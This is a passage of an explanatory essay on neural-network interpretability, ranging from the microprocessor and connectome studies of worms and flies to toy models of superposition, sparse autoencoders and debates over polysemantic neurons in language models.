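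### Repeatable but unexplained

Making the runs identical doesn't explain any of them, as ARC's 432-parameter network already suggested. Horace He's change made Qwen3-235B produce the same output every time, but it didn't show how the network stores Feynman's birthplace or retrieves it in response to the prompt. With random sampling, too, the hard part is explaining why the network gave a token a probability of 57%.

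Repeatability does make it easier to look for that explanation. If a researcher switches off one neuron and the output changes, the cause could be the neuron or a different batch. When two runs without intervention match exactly, the researcher can rule out the batch.

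## Fully mapped systems: a microprocessor, a worm and a fly

A researcher can repeat a run exactly and switch off any part of a system, yet still learn very little about how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, found this when they studied a computer chip with the standard methods of neuroscience. They chose a chip because engineers already know how it works, so they could check each method's results against a correct explanation, which nobody has for a brain or a language model.

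### A chip studied as if it were a brain

The chip is the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. An earlier team had dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) are connected. This wiring map is the chip's equivalent of a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and synapses in a nervous system. The map is good enough that a simulation built from it runs the original games and records the state of every transistor.

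Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, and the recordings cover about ten seconds of each one starting up.

Their first experiment was like damaging one brain cell at a time. They disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were each needed for two of the games and 186 for only one, and the rest made no difference. The transistors only do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, so it would be wrong to conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong, as someone who got this result from a brain might conclude about its cells. There is no reason to expect the same pattern with a fourth game.

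Jonas and Kording also measured tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity varies with something in the outside world. A few transistors switched on much more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they plotted was directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect these transistors were just more active at some stages of the game than at others.

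Their other methods gave similar results:

| Method | What it found | Why this didn't explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one that stores data | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show how it computes |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs were almost unrelated, but the group was strongly coordinated | Brains show the same pattern, so it reveals little about the mechanism |
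| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that looked like brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed others, and didn't show what the regions do |
| Reducing all the activity to six signals | Signals that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but neither shows how the chip processes information |

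A student of electrical engineering would instead explain that the chip reads an instruction from memory, such as "add these two numbers", carries it out, stores the result and reads the next instruction. A circuit called an adder does the addition. It is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. None of the methods revealed the cycle of instructions or the adder.

Engineers have a short explanation of how the chip works, but the methods did not lead to it. Randomness and missing data can't be the reason, because the chip is deterministic and the data were complete.

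### How far the comparison goes

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor. Brains are slower, work on far more things at once and can often compensate for damage, and their neurons have many more inputs than a transistor. But several of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has a few thousand identical parts and no noise.

A more serious problem is that each game is a program on a cartridge, and the same chip can run any of them. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in their code, so no method of studying the transistors could have found the difference. In an animal or a trained network, by contrast, much of what the system has learned is in the connections. It would have been fairer to ask how the chip adds two numbers.

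Jonas and Kording partly accept this. They say disabling transistors would have told them much more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known processors contain them. They also describe their tests as a check on the naive use of each method. So the study is good evidence that standard methods can return convincing patterns that explain almost nothing, but weak evidence that better experiments would fail too.

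This isn't an argument against mapping, because without the map there would have been no simulation to study. In *Connectomes*, a review of fly brain research, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) use the microprocessor to argue for brain maps, because nobody could hope to reverse-engineer a chip without its wiring diagram. They call connectomes necessary but not sufficient.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

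The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) count 6,393 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 890 gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically. They write that the exact relationship between this wiring and the worm's behaviour is still unresolved.

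The map shows where the synapses are, but not how strong each one is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Modellers commonly assume that 26 of the neurons inhibit others and that the rest excite them.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured signals between neurons directly. They genetically modified worms so that light could activate one neuron at a time, while a microscope recorded the responses of the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310 of them, or 6%. Many pairs with a direct connection on the map reliably showed no response.

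A signal can also take indirect routes, so a fair prediction has to consider the whole network. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the network, using synapse counts for the connection strengths and gene activity to estimate their signs. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger real ones. But over all pairs, the predicted sizes were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

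A computer then adjusted the strength and sign of every connection, without adding any, to fit the measurements as closely as possible. The predictions improved but were still poor, so better measurements of the synapses would probably not be enough.

Some signals don't use the wiring, because neurons also release substances that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on neurons they aren't connected to. For example, when the researchers activated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the map predicted no response. The responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that can't release these substances normally. Signals in the mutants also matched the wiring better, though still not well. A search of the whole dataset found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way.

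The modified worms were unusually sluggish, and the researchers held them still, so signals may differ in a healthy, moving worm. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing. But the responses to RID are hard to attribute to the simulation, because RID has no direct connection to any of the three types.

### Predicting the worm with two variables

Brennan and Proekt (2019), in *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, predicted what worms would do next without using the wiring between their neurons. They started with another group's recordings of about 100 neurons in each of five worms. The researchers could identify 15 of these neurons in every worm.

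Averaging each neuron's activity across the worms didn't work. The neuron RIML, for example, is involved in crawling backwards. Its activity during that behaviour followed a consistent pattern within each worm, but the pattern differed between worms, and the average resembled none of them. Brennan and Proekt could recognise the start of backward crawling from a worm's own past activity, but they did no better than chance when they used the average of the other four worms.

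They then looked at how the activity of all 15 neurons changed together. We can picture the activity at any moment as a point in a 15-dimensional space, with one dimension for each neuron. As the activity changes, the point tends to move round one of two loops. One loop corresponds mostly to forward crawling and the other mostly to backward crawling. The model's only two variables are which loop the point is on and how far round that loop it is.

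Brennan and Proekt tested the model on 11 worms from a different study. It used a worm's position on the backward loop to predict how long, on average, the switch to forward crawling would take, up to 30 seconds ahead. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.74. Predictions based only on how long backward crawling usually lasts were clearly worse. The two variables also identified the current behaviour correctly about 81% of the time in worms not used to build the model.

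This is an effective theory of part of the worm's behaviour, and good evidence for emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it. The loop and the position on it play the same role as the overlap in a Hopfield network. Theorists derived the law for the overlap from the weights, but Brennan and Proekt found their loops in recordings. Their model doesn't explain how the neurons and synapses produce the loops.

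It also covers a narrow range of behaviour. The worms couldn't move, so the "crawling" is a command inferred from the activity of their neurons. eLife's article on the study, *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts*, suggests that scientists might one day model a human brain without knowing what each neuron does. That may be possible, but a human brain does far more than switch between a few ways of crawling, so the model might need a very large number of summary variables.

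One neuron can sometimes stand in for the whole system. A model built only from RIML was about 75% as informative as one built from all 15 neurons, because RIML is tightly linked to the others. This is a good reason to be cautious about tuning curves, since a neuron can predict a behaviour very well without producing it.

Where the two loops come close together, the model can't reliably predict which one the worm will follow. Noise in the neurons might cause this, but *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* points out that a fully deterministic network can also switch between states in a way that looks random.

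### One rhythm from many different circuits

Crabs and lobsters have a small group of neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with many combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties, and found that very different combinations can produce almost the same rhythm.

One type of neuron in this circuit fires in bursts, and averaging also fails to reproduce its behaviour. Brennan and Proekt describe work in which the simulated neuron fired in bursts when modellers used electrical measurements from a single animal, but not when they averaged measurements from several.

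The two small XOR networks, A and B, show how this can happen. If we average each weight and bias in A with the corresponding one in B, we get

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.5), y = h1 − 0.5·h2

For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), this network outputs 0, −0.25, 1 and 0.75 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Each original network works because its weights fit together, and the averaged weights do not.

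A biologist therefore can't complete a wiring map by using typical values for the missing numbers. The values have to come from the same animal, and Brennan and Proekt say nobody can yet measure enough of them at once, even in the simplest nervous systems. Anyone with an artificial network's weights already has values that all come from one network, but an explanation of that network may not apply to another that does the same job.

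### Fly models that predict experiments

The fruit fly provides the strongest evidence that wiring can reveal function. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using a connectome with about 50 million synapses. In their model, each signal a neuron receives raises or lowers its voltage, which then drifts back to its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Whether a signal raises or lowers the voltage depends on which chemical the sending neuron probably releases. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by the effect of a single synapse, which is the only number the researchers adjusted.

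When researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, also became active. This happened in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled strengths. The result therefore depended on the fly's particular wiring.

The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, and it was wrong about four. Its predictions were therefore 95% accurate, but predicting "no" every time would have been 87% accurate, since only 14 types made the proboscis extend. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of those 14.

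The model's accuracy over all 164 testable predictions was 91%, or 84% without this experiment. Some of the successes were surprising. For example, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons previously thought to attract flies to low concentrations of salt would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis. Experiments confirmed this, as well as the prediction that the effect would be too weak to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food.

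The model also made a correct prediction about the neurons that make a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. From those connections alone, one would expect both groups to activate the cell. The model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. When the researchers silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the second group could activate the cell too. This suggested that those three neurons normally weaken the second group's effect, though nobody had yet tested that in a fly.

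Shiu and colleagues had to make some strong assumptions. Their model ignores the shapes of neurons, gap junctions and signals outside synapses. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, which may explain why the model got some inhibitory neurons wrong. Changing the strength of every synapse by 30% barely affected the model's accuracy, but whether synapses were excitatory or inhibitory mattered a great deal. When the researchers assumed that the chemical glutamate excites neurons instead of inhibiting them, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

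In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They didn't know the properties of the neurons or the strengths of the synapses, which left 734 free parameters. They set these by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

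They trained 50 networks in this way and compared the best ten with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Together, the ten networks correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more to light or to dark for all 32 cell types where the answer was known, and identified the two families of neurons known to detect the direction of motion.

Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the real wiring and random parameters, the networks still predicted light and dark preferences well, but not the direction of motion. Networks that specified only which cell types connect to each other didn't make accurate predictions even after training.

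The wiring and the task together still didn't determine a single mechanism. In some of the 50 networks, a neuron called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The upward and downward groups differed by less than half a percent in their average error on the task. They worked differently because two of the neurons that feed into T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A single recording of T4c in a fly would be enough to choose between these two groups.

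These results don't necessarily conflict with the findings in worms, because the tests were different. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response for every pair of neurons they had measured. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two circuits with clear inputs and outputs, and they expect their model to do badly where signals outside synapses are important. Predicting that a strong pathway will activate a muscle is much easier than predicting the size of thousands of weak responses.

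There is similar disagreement about the fly's visual system. According to *Connectomics 2.0*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University found that models based on wiring often predict roughly what a cell responds to but get the details wrong. Cells with similar connections didn't always respond similarly. Clandinin compares the models to a pointillist painting whose picture is clear from a distance but in which no single dot is reliable.

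### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In early 2026, the startup Eon Systems showed a simulated fly in a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the simulation had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and produced several behaviours. Some people described it as an "uploaded" fly, but Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and says that it builds on the published connectome and existing models, including that of Lappalainen and colleagues.

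*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes neuroscientists' objections, including the question of how a simulated brain could control a body without a nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents the first map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord together. It reports that the sensory neurons with the most influence on a motor neuron are mainly those in the same part of the body, so a model of the brain alone would leave out many of the local loops that help control the legs.

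In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) then showed how little a realistic walk can prove. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. Signals from the body's sensors went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. A separate artificial network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The researchers trained only this network, by reinforcement learning, to imitate the movements of real flies.

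The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though its "brain" was modelled on that of a worm, an animal with no legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is scientifically meaningless and that its success reveals nothing about either animal. The trained network could learn to produce the right movements from almost any sufficiently varied input, so the walking didn't show that the "brain" was correct.

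The researchers suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, but they didn't try one. A reviewer asked them to test both a random network and a shuffled version of the worm's wiring. Other reviewers noted that crawling in worms and walking in flies are both rhythmic, so the worm network may have supplied a useful rhythm. One of them also asked how the researchers would have recognised a bad model if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses in a reasonable way.

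A model that imitates an animal's behaviour should have to pass further tests before anyone treats it as an explanation. One way to test it is to check its predictions about what happens inside the animal, and whether those predictions depend on the wiring. Shiu and colleagues did both by comparing their model's neurons with real ones and by shuffling the connection strengths, which made the model fail. They also trained no separate network to produce the behaviour.

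The experiment didn't test Eon's fly directly, and that fly may work differently. The researchers don't reject connectome models in general. Three of them also worked on *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which used the fly's own wiring to look for the circuit behind its walking rhythm. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that Brunton had already reviewed several grant applications for projects like Eon's.

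### Missing data and missing explanations

Biologists face two problems in getting from a wiring map to behaviour. The first is that the map is incomplete. *Connectomics 2.0* points out that the fly map doesn't directly show which connections excite and which inhibit, and that it omits electrical synapses. It also records one moment in the life of one animal, so it can't show how connections change as the animal learns. Kyllmann and Keesey add that the number of synapses between two neurons doesn't translate directly into the strength of their connection, and that other brain cells, called glia, also affect how signals pass between neurons.

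The second problem is to explain the behaviour once the data are complete. Artificial networks have only this second problem:

| System | Connections | Strengths and signs | Explanation of how it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | Known | Not needed, because the switches follow known rules | Complete, from the engineers who design such chips |
| Worm | Almost all known | Mostly estimated | Partial |
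| Fly | Mapped in a few animals | Estimated from synapse counts and likely chemicals | Good for some circuits |
| Language model | Known exactly | Known exactly | Partial |

A language model has no chemicals drifting through it, and its weights stay fixed while it runs unless someone changes them. Unlike a biologist studying a worm, a researcher studying a model can record every activation and repeat an experiment on an identical copy.

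Applying the evidence from animals to artificial networks therefore requires care. The worm's signals differ from its wiring partly because some of them travel outside it. This can't happen in a language model, so the worm study is no reason to think that a language model's weights leave something out. The chip is a closer comparison, because its data were complete, as they are for a language model. If switching off a neuron in a language model removes one ability, the neuron may still not be specific to that ability, just as the 186 transistors only seemed to belong to a single game.

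## Toy networks: how concepts can be spread over many neurons

If a network represents concepts as patterns across many neurons, an ability can depend on a neuron that isn't specific to that ability. Researchers call this kind of representation distributed. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that the term covers two different ideas, composition and superposition. A network with one neuron for "red" and one for "circle" uses composition when it represents a red circle by activating both. A network uses superposition when it represents more features (such as "in Arabic script") than it has dimensions, so their activation patterns have to overlap.

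*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things, doesn't prove superposition. Suppose one feature raises the activations of two neurons, and another raises the first and lowers the second. Each neuron responds to both features, but the two features fit exactly into two dimensions, and adding or subtracting the activations separates them perfectly.

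According to the superposition hypothesis, real networks represent far more useful features than they have neurons, and store these features as overlapping directions. The hypothesis predates *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which showed that ordinary training can produce superposition in very small networks.

### Three features in two numbers

The toy network has to squeeze a list of n features, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then recover it:

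h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. The network reads the features back using the same directions, so the reading for feature i is the dot product of h with column i, plus a bias. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

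The best way to store three equally important and equally rare features in two numbers is to give them directions that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. We can use (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and set the biases to zero.

When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, h is (1, 0). The readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the output is exactly right. When features 1 and 2 are both active, their readings are 0.5 instead of 1, because each feature lowers the other's reading by 0.5.

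| Active features | First number | Second number | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

We can learn little from either of the two numbers alone. If the first is −0.5, either feature 2 or feature 3 is active, but we can't tell which. If the second is 0, the active features could be 1 alone, 2 and 3 together, all three or none. A researcher who recorded only the first number might look for something that features 2 and 3 have in common, even though they could be unrelated. We could also rotate the whole triangle by 30 degrees, which would change the numbers for almost every input but leave every output the same.

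The two numbers together contain more information than the readings. Only the first and last rows of the table have the same pair of numbers, so a more elaborate reading method could tell all the other combinations apart. Mathematicians know this from compressed sensing, which recovers a long list from a few measurements when most of its entries are zero.

### How rare the features have to be

Suppose each of the three features is either off or at strength 1, and is on with probability p, independently of the others. A network could give features 1 and 2 a number each and ignore feature 3. Its best constant guess for feature 3 is p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle has a total squared error of 0.5 when exactly two features are on and 3 when all three are, so its average error is

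1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³

If p is 0.5, ignoring a feature gives an error of 0.25 and the triangle gives 0.56. If p is 0.05, the errors are 0.048 and 0.004. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, so near that point a tiny change in how often features occur can change which arrangement is better.

Elhage and colleagues found sharp switches of this kind in trained networks too, and call them phase changes. For example, a network that has one number to store two features either uses it for only one of them or stores the two as opposites, +1 and −1, in which case it can't represent both at once. Krakauer and colleagues list an abrupt change at a threshold and a condensed internal representation among their conditions for emergence, and this behaviour meets both.

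Without the final ReLU, the readings of −0.5 would count as errors, and the network never did better by storing more features than it had numbers. With the ReLU, a network that had two numbers for five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important when every feature was usually active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

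In a larger experiment with 400 equal features and 30 numbers, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

D_i = |W_i|² / (the sum over all j of (Ŵ_i·W_j)²)

Here W_i is the direction of feature i and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. For the triangle, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, since three features share two dimensions. The fractions in the trained networks clustered at a few values, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere.

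Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly specific to their toy network, and it gets messier when the features differ. Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles if there is room, while features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes two outcomes even for equally important features. In partial representation, the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out, and in full representation it stores them all.

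### From two numbers to neurons

The hidden numbers in this toy have no nonlinearity of their own, so they are more like a transformer's residual stream than its neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with ReLU neurons in the middle, using ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron stood for one feature. When features were rarer, some neurons stood for several and others for one. When features were active 4% of the time or less, each corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons make ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so someone studying one neuron would have seen it respond to four unrelated features.

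Training can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with a single on/off neuron and four features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, three tokens are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is 3/4 × ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both. The team had tried to build language models without superposition, even letting only one neuron be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

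### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

They turned instead to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. For a vector of activations a, it computes a strength f_i for each feature and then a reconstruction â:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·(a − b) + c_i)

â = b + (the sum of f_i·d_i over all features)

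The d_i are directions of length 1, and training sets them along with e_i, b and c_i. The objective is to minimise

|a − â|² + λ × (the sum of all f_i)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second is a penalty that makes it expensive to use many features at once.

We can see why this might work by applying it to the triangle. When only feature 2 is active, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the right direction needs one feature of strength 1, for a penalty of λ. One whose directions lie along the axes needs two features, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 1.37λ.

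The penalty also makes the reconstruction worse. Even with the right direction, the best strength for a feature of true strength s is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes back as 0.9 and one of strength 0.05 disappears. Raising λ gives descriptions with fewer features, which are easier to read but less accurate.

An autoencoder may even add features beyond the three that the network has. When features 1 and 2 are both active, describing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single extra direction at (0.5, 0.87) would describe the combination with a penalty of λ. If the combination is common enough and the list has room, training may well add that direction.

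Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. It had features for DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matches the feature. Its direction has a sizeable component in 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Such sharing is roughly what one would expect from the toy networks, since a passage is rarely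 in two languages at once.

### Doubts about the features

A feature that is easy to explain may reveal nothing about what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of the Pythia language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations of the resulting networks. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used the explanation to judge which tokens activate it. In many cases, especially with the larger models, these judgments were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.

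The features from random networks, however, mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, and unlike those from trained networks, they didn't become more abstract in later layers. A network with random weights still passes on information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find a readable feature for the word *file*. Bricken and colleagues saw many such features when they shuffled their model's weights. Their experiments on removing features are better evidence than readability, because the autoencoder is trained without information about how the activations affect the model's output.

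Different training runs can also produce different lists of features. The autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64. The autoencoder with 4,096 had three, which responded mainly to letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text, respectively, and the autoencoder with 16,384 had even more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and conjecture that an unlimited list would reveal an ideal set of features. But the splits didn't form a neat tree, because some features merged as others divided.

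They have some evidence that the features aren't arbitrary. When they trained a second transformer from a different seed, its autoencoder found an Arabic feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature from the first. This is a close match, but they had chosen that feature because it was easy to study, so we can't tell from it how many of the other 4,095 would reappear.

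Reconstruction is also incomplete. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model lost 21% of the benefit it gets from those neurons. With 131,072 features it lost 5.5%. Such percentages can understate the damage. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.5 when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and would rise to 7.0 if the activations were all zero. The autoencoder has recovered 90% of the benefit, but the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 may undo a large part of the model's training.

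Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually left the model performing no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that it is hard to convert a drop in performance into computing power reliably. The drop is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain a whole model, because that takes autoencoders at many layers and their errors may add up.

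### What the weights between features show

Even a perfect list of features would not make the weights easy to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, consider the total effect of one feature on another through the residual stream. The stream has too few dimensions to keep all the features apart, so they overlap, and some of these effects are by-products of the overlap that are useless or even harmful to the model. In the triangle, every feature has a weight of −0.5 to each of the others, even though the features may be unrelated. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

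These weights can still affect behaviour on unusual inputs. In the triangle, adding features 2 and 3 at strength 0.2 each lowers the reading for feature 1 from 1 to 0.8. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input as superposition increased. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that training toy networks to resist such changes also reduced their superposition.

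Researchers can measure superposition exactly in a toy network, because they chose the features themselves, but not in a language model, whose true features nobody knows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes estimating the number of features from the activity of a sparse autoencoder, but the estimate is only as trustworthy as the autoencoder.

Features might not be directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. If a vector's direction stood for one concept and its length for that concept's intensity, lengthening the vector should only have strengthened the same effect. Hewitt deliberately looked for vectors that break this pattern, so the experiment shows that they exist, but not that they are typical.

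### Does superposition occur in MLP neurons?

Some researchers now doubt that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames flawed architecture and weak tools for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an image model with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. In smaller versions of an improved model, neurons covered broader categories, such as every kind of car, instead of unrelated things. Toy networks can likewise merge features into one when the features tend to occur together and there isn't room for all of them. Most of the toy experiments used independent features, so there was nothing sensible to merge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron in a language model rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

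Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a typical transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since compression is unnecessary anywhere in a model with spare capacity.

Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Computation in superposition is at least possible, since Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that compute absolute values this way. But a later toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons is a doubtful example. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's performance advantage to an accidental mixing of its inputs, without which the advantage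 vanished.

Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This is plausible because the stream can have far fewer dimensions than there are neurons adding to it. If a model has 30 layers, each with four neurons per dimension of the residual stream, then 120 neurons add to the stream for each of its dimensions.

The last argument relies on VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into components. VPD found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains the idea behind such methods using the toy network, where a column of W matters only when its feature is active, so each column should count as a separate component. VPD's count is good evidence only if the method finds nearly all the components,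 and it might miss those that are rarely active.

Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from 512 neurons, but they chose that number, and an autoencoder with spare capacity can split one feature into several or add directions for common combinations of features. Their result is therefore not necessarily a counterexample. The Arabic feature does show that a concept can involve many neurons, but this is possible without superposition.

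If Linsefors is right, an MLP layer at full capacity has no more features than neurons. Its neurons could still be hard to interpret because, even without superposition, a single neuron can do better by responding to two unrelated things than to one.

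## Measurements of single neurons in language models

Anyone with a language model's weights can pick one neuron, find the texts that activate it most and try to work out what they have in common. Researchers who tried this in 2023 failed with nearly every neuron, but in 2026 two groups reported success with the great majority. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, took part in the research in both years and thinks that he and others misread the earlier evidence.

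### Almost nothing readable in 2023

At OpenAI, Cammarata started a project that used one language model to describe the neurons of another. By the project's loosest criterion, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had a person rate the interpretability of neurons in their one-layer transformer from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median score for features from their sparse autoencoder was 12.

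Anthropic researchers concluded in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Much of the field then turned to sparse autoencoders and rarely studied neurons directly.

Models, tools and researchers' standards for a good description all changed between 2023 and 2026, and a rise from 2% to 90% could come from any of these changes. To separate their effects, researchers need to apply new tools to an old network, as Cammarata did with an image model.

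### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

Neuron 4e:55 in the 2014 model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron after *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, discussed it and explained such neurons by superposition.

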